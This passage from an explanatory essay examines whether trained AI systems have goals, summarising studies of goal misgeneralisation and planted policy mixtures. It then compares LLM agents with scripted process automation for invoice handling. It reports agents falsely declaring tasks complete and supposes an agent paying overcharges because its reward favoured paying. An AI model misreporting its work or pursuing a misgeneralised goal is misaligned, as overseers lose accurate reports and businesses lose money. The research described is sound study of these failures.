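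In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. In training, there were two chests for each key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys no longer helped them open chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

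Calling these tendencies goals raises two difficulties. First, Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system gets low reward and its behaviour fits Orseau and colleagues' descriptions of agents better than their descriptions of devices, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they never formally define how low the reward has to be. Second, the two parts of the CoinRun networks learned different stand-ins for the coin. The actor, which chose the moves, learned a direction, and the critic, which predicted future reward, learned a location, so it would be misleading to say that the whole network had one goal.

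### Consistent preferences among new objects

In a larger experiment, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether such tendencies follow a pattern. They trained 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then had a second stage of training with another object. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

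If an agent's choices are consistent, a single score *s* for each object should predict them:

P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the data, then used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each held-out pair. They were right for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The method would have failed for an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, and nothing in training had ruled out such cycles.

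Consistent preferences are easier to explain by a goal than by a loose collection of habits, but a network that moves more strongly towards crosses than towards rings would produce the same ranking. It is also hard to predict which features an agent will favour. Shape mattered more than colour in these mazes, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it followed colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time.

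The order of training also mattered. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Version E is also trained in stages, first to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to settle invoices. If the maze result carries over, the last reward won't simply replace the preferences learned earlier. Brown and Young used small networks in a deliberately simple setting, so it is still a guess that the result applies to Version E.

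### Plans that researchers could change

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network plans a route or reacts to one square at a time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had only learned from reward which moves to make, and had no search procedure like a chess program's.

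The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal values. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's internal values than with the board alone. Together, their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked path with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait five turns before moving, the predicted paths became more accurate.

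Probes can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the network took the short route. They then altered its internal values at certain squares,

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

where *g* is the list of values for a square and *w* is the pattern that the probe associates with, say, "never enter this square". They tried this on 200 levels of each of two types, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs per type.

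| What the researchers tried to change | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the longer route. So in most cases the researchers changed the path and the boxes still reached their targets.

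This is strong evidence that training can produce planning that nobody programmed. The goal is easier to explain, because the developers had rewarded the network for solving the puzzles. Bush and colleagues changed how the network solved them but did not try to give it a different goal. They caution that it is still unknown whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

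### Characters and habits in language models

The game networks were not trained on text, so imitation of characters in text can't explain their behaviour. Such imitation is a serious possibility for language models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their post compares the model to an actor or an author. On this view, a user of the product is talking to something like a character in a story.

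Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a time when Claude told the company's employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Rewarding useful answers probably didn't lead Claude to invent that outfit, but a model continuing a story about a helpful office worker could easily do so.

A model can still have goals under the imitation reading. A character in a story can pursue an outcome despite many obstacles, and a model that simulates the character well will choose actions that lead to that outcome. But the goal should change when the character does, so a company couldn't assume that a version E tested under one prompt would treat an overcharge the same way under another.

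Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, used training by reward to select between two patterns of behaviour that a model had already learned. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on 1,500 transcripts by two invented characters. Alice correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. Bob did the reverse. The resulting model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

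The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and never rewarded the use of either name. The model began to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The same questions appeared under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge to answer those labelled B.

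The mathematics behind this is a weighted mixture of policies:

π(*y* | *x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ πᵢ(*y* | *x*)

where *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. In the idealised version, the policies πᵢ stay fixed and the reward changes only their weights *w*ᵢ. The policy that earns most in training takes over, together with whatever it does elsewhere. In another experiment the labels were years. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it performing badly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027.

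A high score in training would look like the pursuit of correct answers, yet changing one letter in the prompt would end that appearance, as the habit reading predicts. But Barzdukas and colleagues put the habits there on purpose, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like this. Their experiment shows that training by reward can select a bundle of habits, but it is little evidence about how often this happens.

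### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different approach and asked whether a model's errors are consistent. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the company owes $1,800 for the lamps. One agent pays $2,000 every time. Another pays $1,600 half the time and $2,000 the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 200² = 40,000. The first agent's error is all bias, and the second agent's is all variance, since its payments average $1,800. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

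The researchers measured the share of error that came from variance in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. The share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

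On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally consistent or less so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post by RobertM, argues that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model that made almost no errors would still score close to 1, the incoherent end of the scale, if those few errors were random, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the main finding, replying that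 it would be much better if a model's errors were mostly variance, because any unwanted goal would then be less likely to persist from one run to the next.

The effect of length may also have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only a few answers, while a long one can support more. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

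RobertM is right about the limits of the measure. Scattered errors are compatible with having a goal, since an archer with a shaky hand misses in all directions even when aiming at the target. But they do count against the claim that these models mostly failed because they were competently pursuing a different goal.

Even that conclusion doesn't extend to version E. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had no serious problem of the second kind, but version E's reward does. If version E paid every overcharge, it would follow its training objective perfectly, and its errors would be completely consistent.

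### The objection that the prompt supplies the goal

Someone could accept all this and still deny that a language model has goals of its own. Version D does nothing without an instruction. If the company writes "reject every invoice" instead, the same parameters will produce rejections. The goal seems to belong to whoever wrote the prompt, with the model only a tool for reaching it.

A system can pursue a goal regardless of where the goal came from. A route planner, for example, is goal-directed once a driver types in a destination. The objection is better understood as a claim that training gives a model only abilities, and that its goals come entirely from the prompt. Researchers can test that claim by giving a model a clear goal and checking whether anything else influences what it does.

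Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal in the prompt. Their score compares a model's average result *R* with two others:

GD = (*R*_model − *R*_random) / (*R*_full − *R*_random)

Here *R*_random is the result of acting at random, and *R*_full is the result the model should get if it used all its relevant abilities. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was imprecise. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model should reach 17 cm given its measuring skill but reaches only 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

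The researchers estimated *R*_full by testing the skills separately. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

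The models kept roughly the same order across different tasks. Since they all received the same goals, the differences must come from the models. One possible cause, according to Everitt and colleagues, is that developers trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues the goal in the prompt only weakly, or that it is also pursuing a second goal from training. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures progress only towards the first goal. All eight models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current models.

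In a newer experiment, reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it had more than a habit of moving in certain directions. The experiment also found a pull towards something that the prompt's goal didn't require.

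The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time in these grids, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

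This resembles the behavior of the game agents that hoarded keys, except that no one had rewarded this model for collecting keys in the experiment. Perhaps it had learned from text that keys in mazes are worth having. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained what keys and doors were. The effect was much smaller than that of the stated goal.

Researchers can also let the model choose its own goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. People who took the same test explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models settled on a single solution and kept exploiting it, or did surprisingly badly. Behavior varied little among copies of the same model but differed from one model to another. Training had evidently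 given each model its own way of acting when no goal was assigned, though a fixed routine would explain that as well as a goal would.

The objection is therefore mostly right about where a language model's main goal comes from, but wrong that training adds no direction. No instruction covers everything. For example, "Settle these invoices correctly" doesn't specify how many contracts to check, how long to wait for a supplier's answer, or what to do when the payment tool rejects a payment. Training fills these gaps, and version E was trained with a reward that favoured paying.

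The three readings don't fit every system equally well. The maze and Sokoban networks had goals in the modest sense that they reached the same outcome by new routes, and in the maze nobody had intended that outcome. For language models, the evidence doesn't yet show whether the model has a goal, plays a character who has one, or has learned enough habits to act as if it had one. The company can still find out which of these matters most in version E. It can take invoices on which "settled" and "correct" require different payments, vary the office described in the prompt while keeping the amounts fixed, then block the usual payment route and record what the agent tries next.

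## What happens when an agent replaces a script

A company that switches from version A of its invoice system to version D replaces fixed steps with a model that chooses its own. People who recommend this usually argue that an agent takes less work to set up and handles screen changes better. Few researchers have compared a script and an agent on the same job, but two small experiments give a first idea of what the company would gain and lose.

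### Fetching reports from a medical portal

In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) automated a task a doctor had been doing by hand, collecting her patients' mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website. The site had no download button, and it listed letters about upcoming operations under names similar to the reports'.

The researchers wrote a script with Playwright, a library that controls a web browser, and built an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small Google model. Both programs processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The table combines the two rounds.

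| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports fetched, out of 142 wanted | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents fetched | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy over 456 decisions | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Each decision was whether to fetch or skip a listed document. The script made 5 mistakes, while the agent made 16, took about 13 times as long and cost about 6 times as much.

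The agent missed five reports, all in the first round, when it found 66 of the 71 it should have fetched (92.96% recall). A week later it found all 71. Schulz and colleagues could not explain the change, but they could use the script's logs to explain its mistakes. The script sometimes took the largest frame on the page, which wasn't always the report, or opened a frame that was still loading. They corrected the rule and recorded no further mistakes of that kind.

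The paper also reports that both programs collected every expected exam for 100% of the registered patients, which is hard to reconcile with the five missed reports. The counts in the table are a better guide. But they come from one website and one model, and the website's layout never changed, so the test could not show whether the agent adapts to changes better than the script.

### Three tasks for office robots

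Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared UiPath, a commercial RPA product, with an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4 to operate a computer from screenshots. They took three tasks from a public practice site for RPA developers. The first was to copy a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields move every round. The second was to watch an invented share price and report when it fell below $70. The third was to read four invoices and put their details in a file.

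| Task | Script: time, successes | Agent: time, successes | Minutes to build the script | Minutes to prompt the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving form | 140 seconds, 10 of 10 | Froze in its only run | 40 | – |
| Share price | 54 seconds, 10 of 10 | 110 seconds, 9 of 10 | 38 | 10 |
| Four invoices | 20 seconds, 10 of 10 | 203 seconds, 6 of 10 | 240 | 15 |

In their abstract, Průcha and colleagues write that RPA was faster and more reliable. Their data clearly support the claim about speed. For reliability they used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the script and the agent were equally reliable. That probability was 1 for the share price and 0.087 for the invoices, so neither difference was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

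That doesn't show that the two were equally reliable. With ten runs each, the difference would have been significant only if the agent had failed at least five times. Across both tasks, the script succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and the agent in 15 of 20, and the same test then gives a p-value of 0.047. Pooling different tasks after seeing the results is weak evidence, but I would not put much weight on the null result either.

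The agent also had less freedom than version D. Simple instructions often made the program around it freeze, so the researchers gave it complete lists of steps, such as which page to open and which company to select. They also limited the invoice task to the first page of the site. Even then, the agent sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, which usually ruined the run.

### When a script pays for itself

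The invoice task shows the trade-off most clearly, because the script took 240 minutes to build and the agent took 15, but each later run took 20 seconds instead of 203. The total times are equal after *n* runs, where

*n* = (240 − 15) × 60 / (203 − 20) = 13,500 / 183 ≈ 74

At four invoices per run, the script catches up after about 300 invoices. A company that handles 10,000 invoices a month would process that many in about a day.

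This calculation counts a developer's minute the same as a machine's and ignores failed runs. The build time also depends heavily on the developer, who spent about an hour learning to extract text from images and another correcting the format of the output. Without those two hours, the script would catch up after 35 runs.

Counting money instead of minutes moves the result the other way. One run of the agent cost about $0.28. If a developer costs $60 an hour and the script costs almost nothing to run, the script's extra 225 minutes of development cost $225, and it becomes cheaper than the agent only after about 804 runs (225 / 0.28).

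Failures bring the number down again. If four runs in ten fail, as they did here, and a clerk on the same pay needs five minutes to put each one right, the average cost of a run is

0.28 + 0.4 × 5 = $2.28

and the script catches up after about 99 runs. Most of the agent's cost in this example comes from its failure rate, which is also the figure that ten runs measure least well. A better model could therefore change the answer far more than a cheaper one.

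Suppose the script also breaks whenever the invoice site changes, and each repair costs $40. If the script saves $2.28 a run compared with the agent, it still costs less over time as long as the site goes at least 18 runs between changes. If the agent never failed, the script would save only $0.28 a run, and the site would have to go at least 143 runs between changes.

### What two organisations paid for RPA

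Four hours is a very low estimate of the work a script requires in a real company. For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) interviewed managers at a hospital and a large business-to-business company, both of which had spent more than a year on RPA.

The company wanted a bot to process invoices. It signed a $150,000 contract with a vendor, paid consultants $100,000 and assigned three full-time employees to connect the bot to its systems. The bot went into use after 12 months with 60% accuracy and took another six months to reach 95%. Two people still watched it full-time, because one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Five people with the bot could do the work of 20, but the company found the project so painful that it didn't extend RPA to other work.

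The hospital's bot handled insurance paperwork for one department and one insurer. It took about 18 months to deploy and saved roughly a fifth of one person's working time. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and frequent changes to insurers' websites kept breaking it.

An agent could mainly reduce the programming and repair costs. The company would still have to agree on the procedure, give the software access to its accounts and check the payments. Wornow and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4, called ECLAIR, which completed 40% of 30 web tasks that an earlier GPT-4 agent had failed. They judged this far too low for business use, and both the model and the result are now outdated. The interviews are less dated, although two organisations with disappointing projects are too few to establish what RPA usually costs.

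### When the page changes

The hospital's experience is the main reason to expect an agent to do better than a script. The only direct test of this here is the moving form in Průcha and colleagues' experiment, and the script passed it all ten times. A script can, for instance, find a field by its label, wherever it appears on the page. The agent also found the right fields before its software froze. A script can therefore handle changes that its programmer expects, and a change that nobody prepared for would be a harder test.

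In newer experiments, researchers have deliberately changed the websites that agents use. For *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 519 tasks on seven websites, each task once on the normal site and once with an obstacle that a competent user could get around. One task was to mark five unread invoice emails as read, and an agent passed only if the server's records showed exactly those five changes. The obstacles included misplaced labels, decoy records, temporary errors and servers that reported a successful save without saving anything.

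The six main agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their pass rates fell by 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points, and the best agent's rate fell from about 72% to 44.5%. When people tried 140 of the tasks, their first-attempt pass rate fell by only 10 points.

In 75% of the failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. When the server falsely reported success, 70% of runs failed, because the agents didn't read the page again to check. *StressWeb* (2026), another test with altered pages, also warns of agents that stop early and confidently report success. It found that agents repeated the same action in 58% of runs on normal pages and in about 96% under the most disruptive changes.

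When a script can't find a button it needs to click, it often stops with an error, so somebody knows to look. But it will treat a false "Saved" message as a success unless a programmer has written a check for it. Once the check is written, the script performs it every time, whereas an agent may or may not.

Training can even make an agent dependent on one layout. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six versions, each in the style of a different period of the web, and kept the tasks the same. They trained a small open model, Qwen-3 4B, on the oldest version. It completed 23.0% of tasks on that version, but its score fell steadily across the next four, to 9.7% on a modern one. Without this training, it completed 18.8% of tasks on the modern version. Training on five versions together raised its score on all five and on the sixth, which was not used in training.

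How an agent perceives the page also matters. Another small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, varied by about 8 points between versions when it read the page's underlying text, and by 18.8 points when it worked from screenshots with numbered elements. Given this variation, it makes sense that *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises designers to give agents stable layouts and consistent controls, which scripts also need.

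Neither Yin and colleagues nor Ishmam and Marino ran a script on the altered pages. Their results show that agents perform much worse when a website changes, but not whether a script's performance would drop more. It probably would for many scripts, since a changed sequence of screens can stop a script completely. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the measured drop may already be out of date.

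### Scripted tools inside agents

The agent on the medical portal relied on ordinary code for its most delicate steps. The agent found the patient and opened each exam, but a scripted tool checked the document and saved the PDF. The model had instructions not to extract the report itself. Other code, shared with the script, filtered exams by date and keyword and tracked completed downloads.

Schulz and colleagues recommend this design because it gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes and reduces the amount of text the company pays for. Their experiment therefore didn't compare a script with an unaided agent, which might well have done worse if it had to handle the files itself.

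*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) proposes a general form of this arrangement. A developer packages a series of clicks as one named action with fixed inputs and outputs, such as "get directions" from one address to another. The agent combines these actions and uses individual clicks only when no packaged action works. For version D, "look up purchase order" could be such an action. The agent would still decide when to look up an order, but it couldn't click the wrong field in the process.

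### Agents that write a program once

An agent that repeats a job works out the same steps each time, and the company pays for that work again. A model can instead write the steps down as a program, which then runs like version A, without the model.

In an early demonstration, Ye, Cong and colleagues (*ProAgent*, 2023) asked GPT-4 to build a workflow that would read a list of a company's business lines, post the profits of those that served consumers, and email a short analysis to the managers of the others. Of the workflow's seven steps, five were ordinary software operations, one used a model to decide which branch to take, and one used a model to write the email. The researchers showed only this case and didn't measure how often the method works.

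*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes a version for websites. A program first strips a page of everything irrelevant to the task. A language model then writes a complete plan in a single call, a person reviews it, and a simple engine carries it out as often as needed. The model produced a usable plan in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting business listings, 8 of 10 at filling in forms, and 47 of 50 at identifying the technology behind a website. The usable plans gave the right result 95–98% of the time.

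Writing a plan cost between $0.002 and $0.092, depending on the model. Chundru estimates that using an agent to extract data from 500 profiles would cost about $150, because the agent would call the model five times per profile. The estimate falls to $15 if the agent could reuse most of its earlier work. On those figures, a plan pays for itself in the first few runs.

There is reason to be cautious about these numbers. Chundru works for Selfotix, ran the evaluation internally, and calculated the agent's cost instead of measuring it. The design lets the model repair a plan after a page changes, but the evaluation didn't test this. Chundru argues, without giving data, that major changes happen only about once or twice a year. The hospital that Wornow and colleagues studied had a very different experience with insurers' websites.

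*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) deals with this problem directly, across seven groups of tasks and three models. An attempt to write a program may fail, in which case the company has paid for the attempt and still needs the agent. A later change to the screen can also break a working program and force a new attempt. Writing a program is worthwhile only if

(uses before the screen changes) × (saving per use) > cost of all attempts

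Nobody knows the first number in advance. The paper therefore proposes a decision rule, PACE, that limits the possible loss. Under its cost model, total spending never exceeds 1 + ε times what the agent alone would have cost for the same tasks. With ε = 0.1, for example, a company would spend at most 10% more than if it had used only the agent.

*PreAct* (2026) also speeds up repeated tasks and keeps an agent in reserve. It contrasts this approach with systems that store useful routines. Those systems may need fewer steps, but they still call a model every time they use a routine.

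At the invoice company, an agent could work out how to enter a payment on a new supplier's website and save the steps as a program. The program would handle the routine payments, and the agent would run again when the website changed. A clerk could read the saved steps before any money moved, which isn't possible when an agent chooses the steps as it runs.

### How published workflows use a model's output

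Designs that mix scripted steps with a language model are already common among hobbyists and small developers. Tang and colleagues analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows and found that the model most often sits between two steps of ordinary logic. They traced each model's output for up to six steps to see whether it could reach an outside action, such as sending an email or changing a database.

| Route from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
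|---|---|---|
| Through ordinary logic, with no human approval | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No route found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |
| Through human approval | 167 | 2.78% |

In more than two-thirds of the workflows, then, the model's output could lead to an outside action without a detected approval step. The risk varies widely, since outside actions range from adding a row to a spreadsheet to sending a message to a customer. "Ordinary logic" is also a broad category that includes both branches that check the output and steps that only tidy its format.

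The figure for human approval could be too high or too low. Tang and colleagues counted a workflow if even one route passed through a person, so its other actions may have gone unchecked. But they also required explicit signs of approval, such as the phrase "wait for approval", and may have missed less formal reviews. In one template they describe, which has a fuller design, a model improves a draft, a person approves or rejects it by email or chat, and the workflow alerts a manager if nobody answers.

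Protection against errors was uncommon too. Only 1,829 workflows had any of the platform's own error-handling settings, and the researchers could link those settings to a model's output in only 684 of them. Most of these settings retry a failed step or let the workflow carry on without it. They help when a call to the model crashes, but if the model returns an invoice's subtotal as its total, the call has succeeded and the workflow has no error to handle.

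## Whether AI is a continuation of process automation

When a company combines scripted steps with a language model, the line between process automation and AI is hard to draw, and many people conclude that AI is the next stage of automation. They may mean that AI descends from earlier automation, does the same job, works the same way, or will have the same effect on people's work. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, electric motors did the same job in factories as steam engines, but they worked on a different principle and eventually changed the work much more.

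### Ancestry

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) traces computing back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched onto cards. One surviving set uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a portrait of Jacquard. The loom inspired Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer and the card reader that Herman Hollerith built to process census returns.

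The word "automation" came into use at the Ford Motor Company in the 1940s, for equipment that moved parts from one machine to the next without manual handling. Ford set up an automation department in 1947. John Diebold's book *Automation* (1952) popularised the term and urged companies to redesign their products and processes around the new machines instead of mechanising each old step. Office computers later took over payrolls and ledgers, and workflow software passed documents between people. Robotic process automation (RPA) bots eventually took over on-screen tasks that clerks still did by hand in earlier software.

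AI has a separate history from process automation. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that grew out of Wiener's wartime work, supplied one early theory of purposeful machines. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. Some researchers then wrote down knowledge as symbols and rules, while others built systems that learned from examples, including neural networks, which were out of fashion for decades.

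The histories of AI and process automation overlapped several times. Wiener discussed automatic factories in *Cybernetics* (1948). Herbert Simon helped found symbolic AI and also studied how organisations make decisions. His 1960 essay on what computers can do in a workplace is the earliest treatment of the question that Autor and colleagues know of. In the 1980s XCON, the expert system that configured DEC's computers, was both AI and business automation. Machine learning overlapped much less with office software, and as late as 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote that neural networks had played little part in the computer revolution.

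In the most recent crossing, which Weber describes, RPA and workflow platforms added blocks that call a language model. The blocks draft replies to customers, summarise messages or send them to the right employee. One platform lets users place an agent in a standard process diagram like any other step. AI and process automation therefore have some common origins and now share products, but the language model inside version D doesn't descend from workflow software.

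A product's name is not a reliable guide to how it works. Critics accuse some vendors of selling old scripted bots as agents, a practice that the research firm Gartner called "agent washing" in 2025. Weber's survey of 22 systems gives a more favourable picture, at least of the larger vendors. She found that "copilot" usually meant a central model that matched a request to one of several prepared tasks, with the user confirming each step. When vendors later changed the name to "agent", the design also changed, so that the model planned several steps and the user saw only the outcome. But Weber relied largely on vendors' documentation, which described the copilot design explicitly for only four of nine products, so buyers still have to ask what chooses the next step.

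UiPath, a large RPA vendor, sells both kinds of system. Its documentation page *Agents and workflows* recommends agents for diagnosing support tickets, and workflows for processing invoices because that job is "too rule-based and repeatable" for an agent. It also describes a hybrid in which an agent makes the difficult decisions, then hands over to a fixed workflow. By this advice, the invoice company should keep version A and call version D only for disputes. Automating invoices may be harder than the advice suggests, given how much trouble the company in Wornow and colleagues' interviews had with its invoice bot.

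### Function

The argument that AI continues automation usually begins with their shared purpose of moving tasks from people to machines. Version A took over comparing bills with orders, and version D takes over writing to suppliers about the bills that don't match.

The first half of this argument needs qualifying, because machines seldom do a task the way people did it. Autor and colleagues cite cash machines, which replaced much of a bank teller's work although they couldn't verify a signature or make conversation. Technology hasn't always reduced office work, either. In the nineteenth century it sharply increased the demand for clerks to handle routine information. Computers reversed this trend because they were the first machines that could store information and act on it. The history of automation therefore included at least one large break before language models arrived.

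The second half is open to doubt because much AI helps people with a task without taking it over. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, separates automation agents, which should do the same thing every time, from collaboration agents, where some unpredictability can be useful. For example, a person who uses a model to try out ten openings for a letter hasn't handed over the job of writing it. Narayanan argues that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and running without a person. Version D, which pays invoices overnight, would need all three.

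In accounts payable, AI plainly serves the same function as earlier process automation. Elsewhere, whether it does depends on how a company uses the model. Even where it is true that AI continues process automation, the claim is too broad to predict much, since a calculator and a self-driving lorry also move tasks from people to machines.

### Rules that nobody can state

The strongest case that AI breaks with process automation concerns the mechanism. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver can't teach someone to drive by explaining the theory of the car, and a reader can enjoy a poem without knowing the rules of its metre. Economists use the term Polanyi's paradox to describe how people can't program many tasks they perform easily, because they can't state the rules they follow.

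Autor and colleagues based their account of computers on this limit. They call a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Their nonroutine examples are driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque. They said only that the limit held "at present".

With machine learning, a program can fit a rule that nobody has stated. In 2003, reading cheques was already a doubtful example of a task that computers could not do, because LeCun and colleagues had reported in 1998 that a system built on neural networks was reading several million a day. Driving took longer to automate, but some companies now run cars without drivers.

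Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor accept that this happened but still see continuity in it. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a "ladder of generality" on which each new method reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Machine learning replaced the programmer's logic with examples, and a language model often needs only an instruction. On this view, learning is another step in a progression that began with the first programmable machines.

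Both descriptions fit the facts, because the ladder measures effort and Polanyi's paradox concerns what is possible. Compared with a hand-written script, version B's document reader saves a programmer some time on neat, typed invoices. It can also read handwritten ones, which no amount of programming time had achieved. Because it includes a step like this, the ladder is continuous only in the sense that people can keep moving up it.

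Learning doesn't remove every limit on automation. A system that learns from examples needs somebody to provide them, and one that learns from reward needs somebody to define success. Narayanan points out that AI is still much better at tasks whose results people can verify. His essay with Kapoor adds that much of the knowledge in organisations is never written down. Suppose an experienced clerk knows that one supplier always bills its freight a week late and that her manager doesn't mind. This isn't in any script, and a model can't learn it until someone records the exceptions. Learning extends automation from what people can state to what they can demonstrate or check, which covers far more tasks but not all of them.

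Li and Ye (2026), in *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management*, write that language models have "largely invalidated" the division between routine and nonroutine tasks. Their own results suggest that the division has become gradual. They graded tasks in the IT departments of financial firms from L1 to L4 by how ready they were for an agent, based on factors including regulation and how difficult the reasoning was. In a pilot, agents completed 95% of L1 tasks without help, about 70% at L2 and about 40% at L3. Because the grades combine difficulty with regulation, they don't measure exactly what Autor and colleagues meant by nonroutine.

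An agent can attempt a task that nobody has fully specified, but the same pilot contains evidence that it does better with explicit rules. Li and Ye rewrote loosely worded prompts so that each listed the inputs, steps, constraints and expected output, and the completion rate on six easy tasks rose from 75% to 95%. The test used only 20 pairs of prompts, so the increase amounts to about four more completions. They also cite work by Kaltenpoth and colleagues in which adding process rules to language-model agents cut the failure rate from 16% to 1%.

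### Decisions made while the process runs

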